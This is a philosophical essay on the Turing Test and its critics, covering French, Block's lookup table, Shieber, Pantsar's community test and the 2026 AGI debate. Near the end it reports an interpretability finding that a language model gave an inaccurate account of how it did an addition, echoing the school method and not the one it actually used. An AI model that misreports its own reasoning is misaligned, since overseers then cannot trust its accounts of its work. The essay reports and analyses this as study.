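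Few researchers believed that Goostman was intelligent. In *Intelligence is not deception*, the philosopher Markus Pantsar (2025) recalls Copeland's predictions in 2000 that a program might soon fool three judges in ten and that people would hail a pass as a crowning achievement of technical progress. Only the first prediction came true. Pantsar concludes that the test has not yet produced a real false positive, meaning an unintelligent machine that researchers generally accept as intelligent because it passed. But researchers avoided this error by ignoring the result, so the lack of false positives reflects their judgment more than the test's reliability.

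Defenders of the test reply that better judges, longer games and controls would fix the problem. These changes would probably have stopped Goostman from passing. Judges with more time could have pressed it about the camel, and a deliberately weak program in the same contest would have shown how many judges any chatbot could fool. Turing did not want experts on machines as judges, so defenders cannot require them and still call the test his, but a person can ask good questions without being an expert.

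Stricter judges create another problem because they look for anything that gives the machine away, including things unrelated to a lack of intelligence. Correctly answering a long multiplication in half a second exposes a machine at least as surely as giving a wrong answer about camels.

### Passing as sufficient but not necessary

To pass, a machine has to get sums wrong and claim not to know answers it could give, which seems an odd requirement for a test of intelligence. This doesn't weaken Turing's reply that passing is sufficient for intelligence but not necessary, because a machine that gets sums wrong on purpose can still do arithmetic and must also predict which mistakes a person would make.

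The reply leaves the test uninformative about most intelligent machines we might build. Pantsar calls the resulting errors false negatives, cases where we fail to recognise that a machine is intelligent. He thinks Turing was largely concerned with a different kind of false negative, caused by "meat chauvinism", the dogma that only biological systems can be intelligent. Jefferson had argued in 1949 against reading qualities of mind into machines, and Turing's use of typed messages prevents a judge from rejecting a contestant for being made of metal. But the test still requires the machine to behave like a person, which an intelligent machine might be unable or unwilling to do.

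Turing's reply also doesn't help anyone who treats passing as a goal for research. A programmer with that goal has to spend time on spelling mistakes and pauses, which are useless outside the game. In "Turing Test Considered Harmful" (1995), the computer scientists Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued that the goal might damage the field. A later column in Communications of the ACM accepted Turing's idea of judging machines by what they do, but called his choice of this game arbitrary.

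### French's seagulls

Robert French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, agrees that any machine that passed would be intelligent, but argues that the test is virtually useless because only something that had lived a human life could pass. He illustrates this with a Nordic island where seagulls are the only flying animals. Two philosophers there cannot define flight. They reject moving through the air, because a thrown pebble does that, and having wings and feathers, because penguins have both. They settle on a Seagull Test, in which they track a real seagull and a supposed flying machine on two radar screens and certify the machine only if they can never tell which is which. Like Turing, they say that failing proves nothing. Pebbles and soap bubbles fail, as they should, but so do helicopters, jets, bats and albatrosses. The islanders have a test for "flight as practiced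 by a Nordic seagull", French writes, and in his view the Turing Test is likewise a test for intelligence as practised by human beings. The Turing Test also doesn't measure degrees of intelligence, although most of us would say that a dog is more intelligent than a spider and less intelligent than a child.

Helicopters fail the seagull test because they do not move like seagulls. To show that a machine would similarly give itself away in typed conversation, French uses what he calls subcognitive questions. Their answers depend on unconscious associations between ideas, which people build up over a lifetime. The judge first puts the questions to a sample of people from the human contestant's culture. She then asks both contestants and picks the one whose answers are closer to the sample's average as the human.

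One version of French's test uses reaction times. People recognise "butter" as a word more quickly if they have just seen "bread", and a machine would need to show the same pattern across many kinds of word pairs. This may seem unfair, because reaction times have little to do with intelligence, so French also offers ordinary-looking questions. For example, on a scale from 0 to 10, how plausible is "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear, or as the surname of a glamorous film star? Most people find it sweet for the bear but very implausible for the star. According to French, "Flugly" calls up "snugly" and "cuddly" as well as "ugly", and when we think of children, even "ugly" suggests the Ugly Duckling. A machine could not look the answer up, because the word does not exist.

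Banning questions about invented words would not help, because French also asks people to rate dry leaves as hiding places, or pens as weapons. No dictionary definition of dry leaves mentions hiding, but anyone who has played in a pile of them will see the connection. Avoiding all such questions would also rule out jokes, poetry and analogies, leaving the judge with only simple factual questions. French concludes that typed messages cannot separate mind from body as Turing hoped. A person with eyes on their knees would have very different associations with crawling, bicycles and long trousers, and enough questions would reveal this, although where a person's eyes are has nothing to do with intelligence.

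Some philosophers have wanted a harder test, such as Stevan Harnad's "Total Turing Test" (1991), in which a machine would have to do, in general, everything that people can do in the real world. In *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), French argues that no stronger test is needed because the typed version is already too hard for any machine that is not a "carbon copy" of a person.

### Whether text can replace a human life

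French considers two ways in which a machine might get human associations. It could live as we do, or programmers could enter the associations one by one, which he thinks is practically impossible. Peter Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, tried a third way, extracting them from text. His program used AltaVista, a search engine of the time that indexed about 350 million English web pages, to measure how often words appear near each other. In one of its simpler forms, the score for a word *c* as a match for a word *w* is

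score(*c*) = hits(*w* near *c*) / hits(*c*),

where "hits" is the number of pages found and "near" means within ten words. The score estimates how likely *w* is to turn up where *c* does.

For "Flugly", Turney searched for capitalised words beginning with "Flu", reasoning that we judge a strange name by the familiar names it resembles. Such words appeared near "actress" on one of 12,216 pages that also contained "glamorous", near "accountant" on four of 21,682 pages about films, and near "bear" on 421 of 508,833 pages that mentioned "teddy". Turney had decided in advance to convert the lowest proportion to 1 and the highest to 10. This gave the actress 1, the accountant 2 and the bear 10, the same order as French's.

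This is less impressive than it looks, because the actress's rating depends on a single web page and many of the bears were presumably called Fluffy. Turney also used his own judgement to turn each question into a search, although he allowed himself only one attempt at each. In *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions* (2001), French and Christophe Labiouse reported that the program failed on even simple questions of this kind, because it could not take into account context or how the things in a question are related. They added that a clever judge would expose the machine even if it could answer such questions. Turney agreed with French that the test was too strong, since he thought a truly alien intellect would be bound to fail it.

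Language models are a much better version of Turney's idea. They learn from far more text, and they use the whole question rather than counting pairs of words. People who have hidden in leaves have written about it, so a model can learn the association without a body. French's claim that a machine must either live a human life or have every association programmed into it therefore looks wrong. The San Diego results also count somewhat against him, because judges there did particularly badly when they asked about human experiences.

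These results do not refute French, because the judges asked each contestant only roughly four questions, where he had in mind fifty to a hundred, and they had no sample of other people's answers. Zhang and colleagues found that simple programs could tell human answers from machine answers when people could not, so a judge with good statistics might still identify the machine.

French's scoring method has a flaw, which language models make more serious. It relies on a human contestant's ratings being closer to the average than a machine's, but individual people often differ from the average. Suppose a typical person's ratings miss the average by two points and a machine's by only one. Over fifty questions, the judge would almost certainly pick the machine as the human. In general, the machine wins if its mean squared distance from the average is smaller than the person's, and a program trained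 on the writing of millions of people could well achieve this. The judge would do better to check whether a contestant's ratings differ from the average by about as much as a typical person's do.

If a machine can learn the associations from text, French's prediction that no disembodied machine will pass becomes doubtful. A judge who asks about teddy bears and dry leaves is still testing for likeness to a person, as French argued. But passing would prove less than he supposed, because he thought a machine could pass only by acquiring adult human intelligence through experience, and a machine that learned from text might pass without having experienced anything.

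### Why reward deception?

Cameron Jones, who ran the San Diego games with Bergen, calls the test "a game about lying for the models" in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. Pantsar considers this focus on deception an important reason AI researchers do not seem to take the test seriously. He argues that deceiving others doesn't require intelligence, since many birds lure predators away by pretending to be injured, which biologists usually regard as instinct. Intelligence doesn't require deception either. Developers generally want people to be able to recognise a computer as a computer, so they have good reason not to build a machine that could pass.

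Turing hid the contestants to keep the judge unbiased, and Pantsar accepts concealing what a machine is, for example by giving it an ordinary name and email address. But he wants to remove replies designed to mislead, so he does not treat deception as just a side effect of hiding the contestants. He also prefers a version of the game, identified by the philosopher Susan Sterrett, in which a man and a machine each try to pass as a woman, because both then have to pretend, whereas in the usual version only the machine does.

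Pantsar proposes the Community-based Intelligence Test. Researchers introduce an AI system into an existing online community as a new member, without telling the other members about the test. The system then takes part in the community's normal work. Pantsar's example is a group of mathematicians, in which it would write and discuss papers for perhaps two years. Finally, the researchers find out whether anyone recognised it as a machine. If several newcomers joined at the same time, the researchers can reveal that one was a computer and ask which. If the system joined alone, they can ask members to rate one another's intelligence, and the system passes if the members rate it no lower than the rest.

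Under this test, a machine would pass by doing good mathematics, which is also what the human members are trying to do, so developers would not need to teach it slang or spelling mistakes. It could be intelligent in one field without being able to make small talk. Judges would be less likely to suspect everyone of being a machine because they would not be on their guard. If a member asked the machine whether it was a computer, it would answer truthfully and fail, and Pantsar adds that anyone who asks must already be suspicious.

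Pantsar's proposal still partly tests likeness to a person. As long as passing means going undetected, a system that proved a hard theorem every few minutes would fail because its ability would give it away. Only the version with intelligence ratings avoids this problem, which makes it more promising. People in online groups may also be more likely than Pantsar assumes to suspect that a newcomer is a machine. He acknowledges that placing a disguised machine among people who have not been told raises ethical problems, and he has no plans to run the test.

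### Calls to retire the test

At the Royal Society meeting in October 2025, which marked 75 years since Turing's paper, the speakers agreed that the test was obsolete, a judgement that Philip Ball's *Was the Turing test always meaningless?* describes as fairly unanimous. *Nature* published a similar view that year, and King's E-Lab's *Imitation and Intelligence* (2025) reports that experts at an anniversary conference at Turing's old college in Cambridge found the test "outdated and limiting".

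In London, the main complaint was that people are too easy to fool. The computer scientist Wendy Hall said that Turing had overestimated human intelligence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, warned that society is betting enormous sums on the imminent arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the breadth of human intelligence. He attributed this partly to the fact that language models arguably pass the test. Sarah Dillon, a Cambridge professor, said that passing proves only that a machine can imitate some human intellectual operations. Kay suggested that papers should have a half-life, and that Turing's should have had a fairly short one.

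French had already asked researchers to "bid farewell" to the test in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* (2012), but for the opposite reason. He thought no machine could realistically pass if the questions were unrestricted, and that researchers should instead build machines that would never pass but could interact with people in useful ways. The two complaints are compatible only because the test's difficulty depends on the judge, since five minutes of casual chat is much easier to pass than a hundred of French's questions.

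Temtsin, Proudfoot, Kaber and Bartneck defend the Turing Test in the paper reporting their Canterbury trial. They argue that the studies announcing a pass did not follow Turing's instructions closely enough, and that a language model fails when researchers follow them. On this view, it is premature to retire a test that no machine has properly passed. But the defence relies heavily on one older model and an odd prompt, and a newer model could undermine it. It also does not answer French's objection, because the Seagull Test would be just as hard to pass, and that difficulty would not make it a better test of flight.

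### Whether general intelligence has arrived

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen (not the Bergen of the San Diego games) and David Danks, all of the University of California San Diego, argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they define general intelligence as ability across many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with strong performance in each. They do not require perfection or mastery of every task, since no person has either, or a human way of thinking, since the human brain is only one kind of mind. They also do not require a body, since Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and nobody thought him less intelligent for it.

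Chen and his colleagues use the Turing Test only for the lowest of three levels of evidence, which covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next level requires expert performance, such as winning gold medals in olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields, and the highest requires revolutionary discoveries. They hold that the best models have reached the first two levels and that few people reach the third. This use of the Turing Test is sensible because it counts success at imitation as some evidence of intelligence, while a machine that is nothing like a person can qualify in other ways.

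Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, object that Chen and his colleagues have weakened the definition of AGI. They argue that AGI originally meant robust competence in new and varied environments, and that good results on known tests do not establish this. They cite Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old, as proof that a program can pass the Turing Test by exploiting gullible judges. This has some force against the lowest level of evidence but not against the second, because that kind of deception cannot win an olympiad medal. They also list weaknesses of current models, including a lack of lasting goals and difficulty with long chains of reasoning, but newer models can make this list out of date.

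Their other argument is that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. Psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the pigeons also succeeded with new photographs, but this does not show that they could reason flexibly. In a more recent experiment, language models and people rated the reliability of news sources and often reached the same verdict. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, however, people tended to withhold judgement while the models answered confidently. Misplaced confidence is a defect because it leads to errors, but a difference in process is not a defect in itself. Insisting that a machine reach its answers as we do would repeat the islanders' mistake, this time about the machine's internal process instead of its behaviour.

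Alfredo Vannacci makes another version of the objection from process in *AI and the human mind* (2026), a letter to *Nature*. Chen and his colleagues compare people and language models by what they produce, as if both were black boxes. Vannacci replies that only the human mind is a black box, because we know that a language model works by predicting the next piece of text. He thinks this is enough to explain the model's behaviour without appealing to intelligence, so establishing AGI would require behaviour that the known mechanism cannot fully explain.

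That standard is too strict, because a computer's behaviour always results from its mechanism. Vannacci says that AGI is possible in principle, but no computer whose workings we knew could meet his condition. Neuroscientists might one day explain human behaviour just as completely, and we would not conclude that people had never been intelligent. We can also know that a model predicts text without knowing how it solves a particular problem. In Johnson's account, Leon Bergen similarly says that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

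## From passing the test to being intelligent

Even if a machine passed the Turing Test under conditions that nobody disputed, it would take a further step to conclude that the machine is intelligent. Shieber (2007) splits the argument into two claims in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*: a machine that passes can reply sensibly to what a judge says, and anything that can do this is intelligent. Experiments can support the first claim, but people who agree about the experiments may still disagree about the second. Rapaport (2026) observes in *Has AI Succeeded?* that some people infer from a language model's pass that it shows signs of thinking, while others accept the pass but deny that the model is intelligent.

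"Intelligent" has a broader meaning than "clever" in this debate. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), takes it to mean having thought or reason at all, so dull and brilliant people both count as intelligent.

### Three readings of a pass

Proudfoot distinguishes three accounts of why a machine that succeeds in the game should count as intelligent. On the behaviourist account, thinking is just behaving as if you think. Shieber explains the appeal of this view by comparing a cold with fluency in Italian. A boy who coughs and complains may not have a cold, because a cold requires a germ. But if someone has chatted with you for an hour in perfect Italian, it would be silly to say that he is only pretending to be fluent. Behaviourists think that intelligence is like fluency in requiring nothing beyond the behaviour.

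The crudest behaviourist view identifies intelligence with passing the test, so it makes no sense to ask whether a program like Eugene Goostman passed without being intelligent. Block therefore improves the view before attacking it. He removes the judge, who may be gullible or prejudiced, and supposes that we can define a "sensible" reply without mentioning intelligence. On this view, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might say. He speaks of a capacity because a paralysed person who cannot reply, or a machine that believes it is better off playing dumb, could still be intelligent.

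James Moor proposed an evidential reading in 1976, on which a pass is good evidence that a machine thinks, but we might change our minds if we learned more, for instance by opening the machine and finding a person inside. Shieber points out that this is an inference to the best explanation, since we suppose that the machine thinks because that would explain its replies. The philosopher Douglas Stalker objected in 1978 that a better explanation was that the machine was following a computational procedure. Moor answered that his own explanation was at least as good. But as with Vannacci's similar objection, the two explanations need not compete, because a machine that thinks must also work by some procedure. To weaken the evidence, a critic has to explain why a machine that did not think would give the same replies.

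In 2013 Proudfoot defended a third reading, on which intelligence depends partly on how we respond to the machine. The usual comparison is with colour, since on one common view a tomato is red because it looks red to normal observers in normal light. Proudfoot similarly holds that a machine thinks if it appears intelligent to an average judge in an unrestricted game in the actual world. This fits Turing's 1948 remark that intelligence is an "emotional concept".

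Block finds it hard to believe that whether a machine thinks could depend on how gullible people are. Proudfoot partly answers him by referring to an average judge and an unrestricted game. An unusually gullible judge would then not settle the question, just as looking at a white wall through red glasses does not make it red. But we largely agree about what normal light is, and it is unclear whose response should count in the test. In San Diego, students and paid online workers gave quite different verdicts on the same models. The judge also decides which contestant is human, not which is intelligent.

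### Jefferson's sonnet

Jefferson, the neurosurgeon in the 1952 broadcast, thought no performance of this kind would be enough. In a 1949 lecture, he said that a machine would have to write a sonnet because of "thoughts and emotions felt, and not by the chance fall of symbols" before we could agree that it equalled a brain. Turing calls this the argument from consciousness. It applies to any test of behaviour, because a machine could produce the right words without feeling anything.

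Turing replies that the same doubt applies to other people. If the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be that machine, the same is true of a person. Two people could then each believe that he was thinking and the other was not. Instead of arguing about this continually, we adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing expects that most supporters of Jefferson's argument would abandon it rather than doubt that other people think.

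Turing also thought that questioning could reveal a good deal about understanding, as it does in oral examinations, which examiners already use to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, a machine has written a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day", and the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine that could keep answering like this "an easy contrivance".

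Turing's comparison with other people overlooks the evidence we have beyond their behaviour. Each of us knows from our own case that this sort of behaviour can accompany thought, and other people have the same kind of brain and grew up in much the same way. We lack this support in the case of a machine, so it is reasonable to ask for more evidence from a machine than from a neighbour. But Turing is right that a critic who trusts behaviour in people needs a reason to distrust it in machines, and "it might feel nothing" is not sufficient, because the neighbour might feel nothing too.

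Jefferson may also have demanded more than intelligence requires. Turing did not deny that there is some mystery about consciousness, but he did not think we had to solve it before deciding whether machines can think. That is a good answer if thinking is possible without feeling, which philosophers dispute.

### How much a pass should change our minds

On the evidential reading, we can calculate how strongly a pass supports intelligence with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Let *I* mean that the machine is intelligent. Then

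P(*I* given a pass) = P(pass given *I*) × P(*I*) / [P(pass given *I*) × P(*I*) + P(pass given not *I*) × P(not *I*)].

P(*I*) is the prior, the probability we assigned before the test that the machine is intelligent. The numerator is the probability that the machine is intelligent and passes, and the denominator is the probability that it passes, whether or not it is intelligent.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the prior probability that a machine is intelligent is 0.5 and that an intelligent machine passes 80 per cent of the time. If the test is hard, so that an unintelligent machine passes only 1 per cent of the time, a pass raises the probability to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.005), or about 0.99. If the test is easy, so that an unintelligent machine passes 50 per cent of the time, a pass raises it only to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.25), or about 0.62. With a prior of 0.01, a pass would raise the probability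 to about 0.45 on the hard test and less than 0.02 on the easy one.

The formula also shows why Turing could treat success as important and failure as unimportant. Suppose that intelligent machines pass only 5 per cent of the time, because most of them are nothing like people, and that unintelligent machines pass 1 per cent of the time. With a prior of 0.5, a pass raises the probability of intelligence to 0.83, while a failure lowers it only to 0.49. A pass can therefore be good evidence of intelligence even if most intelligent machines fail, provided that unintelligent machines hardly ever pass.

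Playing more games rules out luck, because a program that wins one game by accident will probably lose the next. But if an unintelligent program wins because judges like its slang, it will keep winning with similar judges, and we will learn little more from the hundredth win than from the first ten. To judge whether a machine that passes is intelligent, we need to know what kinds of unintelligent machine could pass and how likely it is to be one of them.

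### Block's lookup-table machine

Block describes an unintelligent machine that would pass the test every time. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched the idea in 1956, but Block worked it out in detail. He argues that because a person can type only so much in an hour, the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite, though enormous. A large enough team of programmers could therefore, in principle, write replies for all of them in advance.

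The programmers would arrange the replies as a tree. The tree starts with one branch for every message the judge might send first, and the programmers write one sensible reply to each. Each reply then has a branch for every message the judge might send next, again with one reply, and so on until the hour is over. The programmers might write what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say, so that the replies all come from one personality. During the test, the machine finds the branch that matches the judge's message, prints the stored reply and waits for the next message.

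The replies would fit the conversation because each is written for a particular history of earlier messages. If the judge asks at the end what he said at the beginning, the tree already contains an answer for the branch on which he said it. Recent news would be a difficulty, but the programmers could imitate an intelligent castaway who has not heard any. Because of how it is built, the machine has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything the judge might type within the hour, and a longer test would only require a larger tree.

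Block concludes that a machine that passes the test by looking up stored replies "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of that pun. Block accepts that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own, just as children do not owe their thoughts to their parents. He compares the lookup-table machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once, black against one and white against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other. The man can play both games brilliantly without understanding chess.

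Block intends the example to refute the behaviourist reading. If intelligence were simply the capacity to reply sensibly, no unintelligent machine could have that capacity, so one conceivable counterexample is enough. Block admits that he cannot say exactly what intelligence needs beyond a certain "richness" of information processing, but he thinks he doesn't have to. If a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, we could reject it without having a better one.

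Block concludes only that one way of producing replies does not count as intelligent. He imagines Martians who behave as we do but whose minds work very differently, and he says that denying their intelligence would be chauvinism. His argument therefore does not support critics who deny that a language model is intelligent merely because it does not process information as people do.

### How the tree grows

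If the judge can send any of *b* messages at each turn, the programmers need *b* replies for the first turn, *b*² for the second and *bⁿ* for the *n*th. George Miller and colleagues estimated in 1960 that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. Block assumes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, though he admits this figure is arbitrary. The table compares a judge who can choose from 10¹⁵ messages with one who can choose from only 1,000.

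| Judge's turn | Replies needed with 1,000 possible messages | Replies needed with 10¹⁵ possible messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10³ | 10¹⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁶ | 10³⁰ |
| 5 | 10¹⁵ | 10⁷⁵ |
| 6 | 10¹⁸ | 10⁹⁰ |
| 10 | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵⁰ |
| 50 | 10¹⁵⁰ | 10⁷⁵⁰ |

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. With Block's figure, the tree would need more replies than that for the sixth question alone. Even for the judge with only 1,000 possible messages per turn, it would need more by the 27th turn. Block gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ for an hour-long test of 100 sentences because he counts every combination of sentences from both sides. The tree needs only the square root of that number, since it stores a single reply to each message.

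Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. This is a good defence against a definition of intelligence, but it leaves his machine little threat to the other two readings. The evidential reading concerns how likely it is that a machine in front of us passed without being intelligent, and a machine that cannot exist does not make this more likely. Proudfoot's account refers to the actual world and so also excludes Block's machine. She and Jack Copeland have also argued that Turing needed to claim only that a machine that does well in the actual world thinks.

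### Shieber's limit on storage

Shieber makes this reply precise. He agrees with Block that passing does not logically guarantee intelligence, and that how a machine produces its replies matters. But he argues that a conversation can itself show that the machine is not using a lookup table, if we assume a limit on how much anything can store.

The calculation uses Shannon's estimate that English carries about one bit of information per character. Each extra character therefore roughly doubles the number of texts a judge might plausibly write, so *n* characters allow about 2ⁿ texts. A machine with storage for *S* replies can cover every possibility only up to a length of about log₂ *S* characters. Shieber derives a storage limit of 10¹⁸⁴ bits from the size of the universe and the smallest region that could hold a bit, and he rounds this up to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe. The table could then cover only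 about 670 characters, or 140 words, which a person can speak in less than a minute. If the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the table could cover about 800 words, which is still less than five minutes of speech.

Block speculated that matter might be infinitely divisible, so that the whole table could fit into something the size of a head. According to Shieber, current physics rules this out, because a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, however finely its matter divides.

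A table with gaps might still pass by luck, so Shieber needs a way to reason from the conversations a judge has tried to those she has not. He borrows one from interactive proofs in computer science, in which a questioner tests a claim by asking unpredictable questions and the chance of being deceived shrinks with every round. If a machine handles most of a large random sample of conversations, it can probably handle a large share of all possible conversations. If it can handle no more than half of all possible conversations, and a judge picks *k* of them at random, the chance that it handles more than three quarters of those is less than e^(−*k*/16). This limit is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

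This argument is weaker when applied to real tests because it assumes that conversations are chosen at random. The San Diego judges mostly made small talk. A modest table of replies to common questions, with some evasive remarks for everything else, would do much better with those judges than in conversations drawn at random from everything one can say in English. Shieber notices a similar problem with rigged demonstrations, in which the questioner keeps to topics she knows the program can handle. His argument applies only if judges are willing to ask things that nobody would have prepared for.

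We can apply the same calculation to a language model by using the model's size instead of the universe's. The largest version of Llama 3.1 contains 405 billion adjustable numbers. At 16 bits each, they take up about 6.5 trillion bits, or roughly 2^43. A lookup table of that size could cover every possible question only up to about 43 characters, or nine words. A language model therefore cannot work as Block's machine does, by storing a reply for every conversation.

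To show that a machine passing the test is intelligent, Shieber's argument also needs the premise that anything with a general capacity for sensible conversation is intelligent if it does not depend on storage as vast as that of Block's machine. He acknowledges that he has answered only Block's objection and that another might succeed. A defender of the test therefore has to consider whether a much smaller machine could also converse without thinking.

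### Whether the table is unintelligent after all

Nearly everyone who hears about the lookup-table machine agrees that it is unintelligent, but Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, thought they agreed too quickly. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) first insists that the table must really contain everything. People tend to imagine an ordinary chatbot made somewhat longer, with a few tricks to save space, such as storing the judge's name in one place instead of having a separate branch for each name. But adding enough of these tricks to make the program practical would be serious AI research, and the result would no longer be obviously unintelligent.

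McDermott estimates that a judge limited to 500 characters and mostly common words could type about 10³⁶⁷ different messages. Fifty turns would give about 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ paths through the tree of possible conversations. He asks who could have written the replies. If an actor playing Aunt Bertha answers the judge directly, this is plainly cheating, because the judge is talking to a person. In his next case, a crowd of actors records answers to every possible next message just before the judge sends it, and the machine plays back the right one. The judge is still talking to people, with a slight delay. The actors could work two turns ahead, or three, or record the whole tree before the conversation starts. McDermott sees no point at which the cheating stops, so he disqualifies any table that actors have written.

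Block anticipated part of this. He says his machine differs from a two-way radio because the people who thought up the replies never hear the questions. That is a real difference, but it hardly supports the claim that the machine passed on its own.

One could also fill the table by transforming a computer program. Suppose, as much of cognitive science does, that a program could model a person's mind well enough to hold a conversation. The program repeatedly reads a message, updates its memory and replies. Compilers, which translate code into a form a computer can run, often speed up a repeated process by writing out its steps one after another. One could do the same with the model, writing out what it would do after every possible message at every turn, and then simplify the result until only the replies remained. Each change is mechanical and leaves the behaviour the same. McDermott asks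 at what point the program, if it was intelligent to begin with, stopped being so. He concludes that we cannot dismiss the possibility that the table is intelligent, and that Block's argument therefore fails.

This goes too far, because a series of small changes can add up to a large one even if no single change seems decisive. A program that multiplies can print a multiplication table, but the printed page does not multiply, since the program did all the calculation while filling it in. Similarly, whatever thinking produced the replies in the lookup table seems to have ended before the conversation began. McDermott would object that we are picturing a clerk who looks things up, and that we can't conclude anything about the whole system from the clerk's ignorance. But even if we leave the clerk out, the machine combines nothing and works nothing out during the conversation.

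McDermott shows that, barring an absurd coincidence, intelligent actors or a working model of a mind would have produced such a table. Sensible conversation would still be evidence of intelligence somewhere in the machine's history, though not necessarily in the machine itself. Language models raise the same difficulty in practice, since people wrote most of the text the models learned from.

### A second explanation for humanlike replies

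A language model learns from human writing and human ratings, so we would expect it to sound like a person whether or not it thinks. The critic therefore has a reason, which Stalker's objection lacked, to expect the same replies from a machine without thought. Training on human text makes an unintelligent machine more likely to pass, so by Bayes' rule a pass is weaker evidence of intelligence. This moves us from the example in which the probability of intelligence ended at 0.99 towards the one in which it ended at 0.62.

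Two pairs of philosophers have developed this idea, but about consciousness and sentience (the capacity to feel) rather than intelligence. Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober's *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* (2024) compares machines of this kind to mimics in nature. The viceroy butterfly's wings resemble those of the poisonous monarch, so birds avoid both. Once we know that the viceroy's pattern evolved because of this resemblance, the pattern is no longer good evidence that the viceroy is poisonous. Likewise, if designers have made a machine to reproduce the outward signs of consciousness, those signs are not good evidence that it is conscious. Schwitzgebel and Pober do not claim that such a machine must lack consciousness. A mimic can have the trait it appears to have, and biologists reported in 1991 that birds find viceroys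 about as distasteful as monarchs.

Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch describe a "gaming problem" in *What Has Feelings?* (2023). Researchers look for behaviour that suggests an animal can feel, but a language model may meet the same criteria because its training text is full of people describing their feelings. An octopus that tends a wound has not read about pain, whereas a chatbot that says it is afraid of being switched off has learned from many stories in which people and machines say such things. Its words are therefore much weaker evidence of feeling than the same words from a person, even if the chatbot does have feelings.

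The argument does not carry over fully to intelligence. One can write "my tooth hurts" convincingly without having a toothache, because writing the sentence doesn't require pain. It is much harder to produce the correct solution to an unfamiliar problem without doing something that solves it. Block similarly argues that a perfect actor could pretend to be in pain, but that it is hard to see how anything could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent. He then introduces his lookup table as an exception, but it needs more storage than any language model has.

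But a machine does not have to pretend perfectly to win a short game with easy questions. If the judge asks how the contestant's day was, a good imitator and a thinking machine will both give a plausible answer. Suppose the thinking machine does so 95 per cent of the time and the imitator 90 per cent. If the prior probability that the contestant thinks is 0.5, a plausible answer raises it only to 0.51. Now suppose the judge instead sets a new problem, which the thinking machine solves 60 per cent of the time and the imitator 5 per cent. A solution raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.92. These figures are also invented, but they show why even an easy win based on small talk is poor evidence of intelligence.

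A judge can rarely be sure that a new problem is really new to the model. The model may have seen something very similar in training and be adapting a remembered solution. Changing the numbers or the story helps, but an outsider cannot search all of the model's training data. Since adapting a remembered solution and solving the problem afresh often lead to the same reply, it would be useful to look at how the model produced it.

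### Evidence from inside a model

Researchers can do this to a limited extent. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The numbers inside a language model are very hard to interpret directly, so the team built a substitute that imitates the model's calculations using parts that are easier to understand. Many of these parts become active for a recognisable subject, such as Texas or rhyming words. The team traced which parts influenced which others for a given prompt, then altered the corresponding activity in the original model to check whether its answer changed as they expected.

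"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes an experiment in which a model was asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered "Austin". The researchers found that "Dallas" activated parts of the model associated with Texas, and that these combined with parts associated with capitals to produce the answer. When they replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it used the intermediate step rather than only remembering that "Dallas" and "Austin" often appear together. They also found a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin working at the same time, so the answer came partly from two-step reasoning and partly from something closer to simple association.

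The model's arithmetic is an even clearer mixture. To add 36 and 59, it used one pathway to estimate the sum's rough size and another to work out the last digit. The second pathway included what the researchers call lookup-table features, which respond when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9. The model therefore contained a tiny lookup table, and it combined the table's output with the estimate to get 95. A person who does the sum on paper also remembers that 6 and 9 make 15. Retrieval is compatible with reasoning if the machine can combine what it retrieves to deal with new cases, which Block's machine never does.

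When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the 6 and the 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The researchers had found that it used a different method. The model had apparently imitated human explanations of the method taught in schools, many of which must appear in its training text. People also misdescribe their own thinking, so this does not show that the model is unintelligent. It does suggest that a judge will learn more about whether a machine can reason by setting it problems than by asking it to explain how it thinks.

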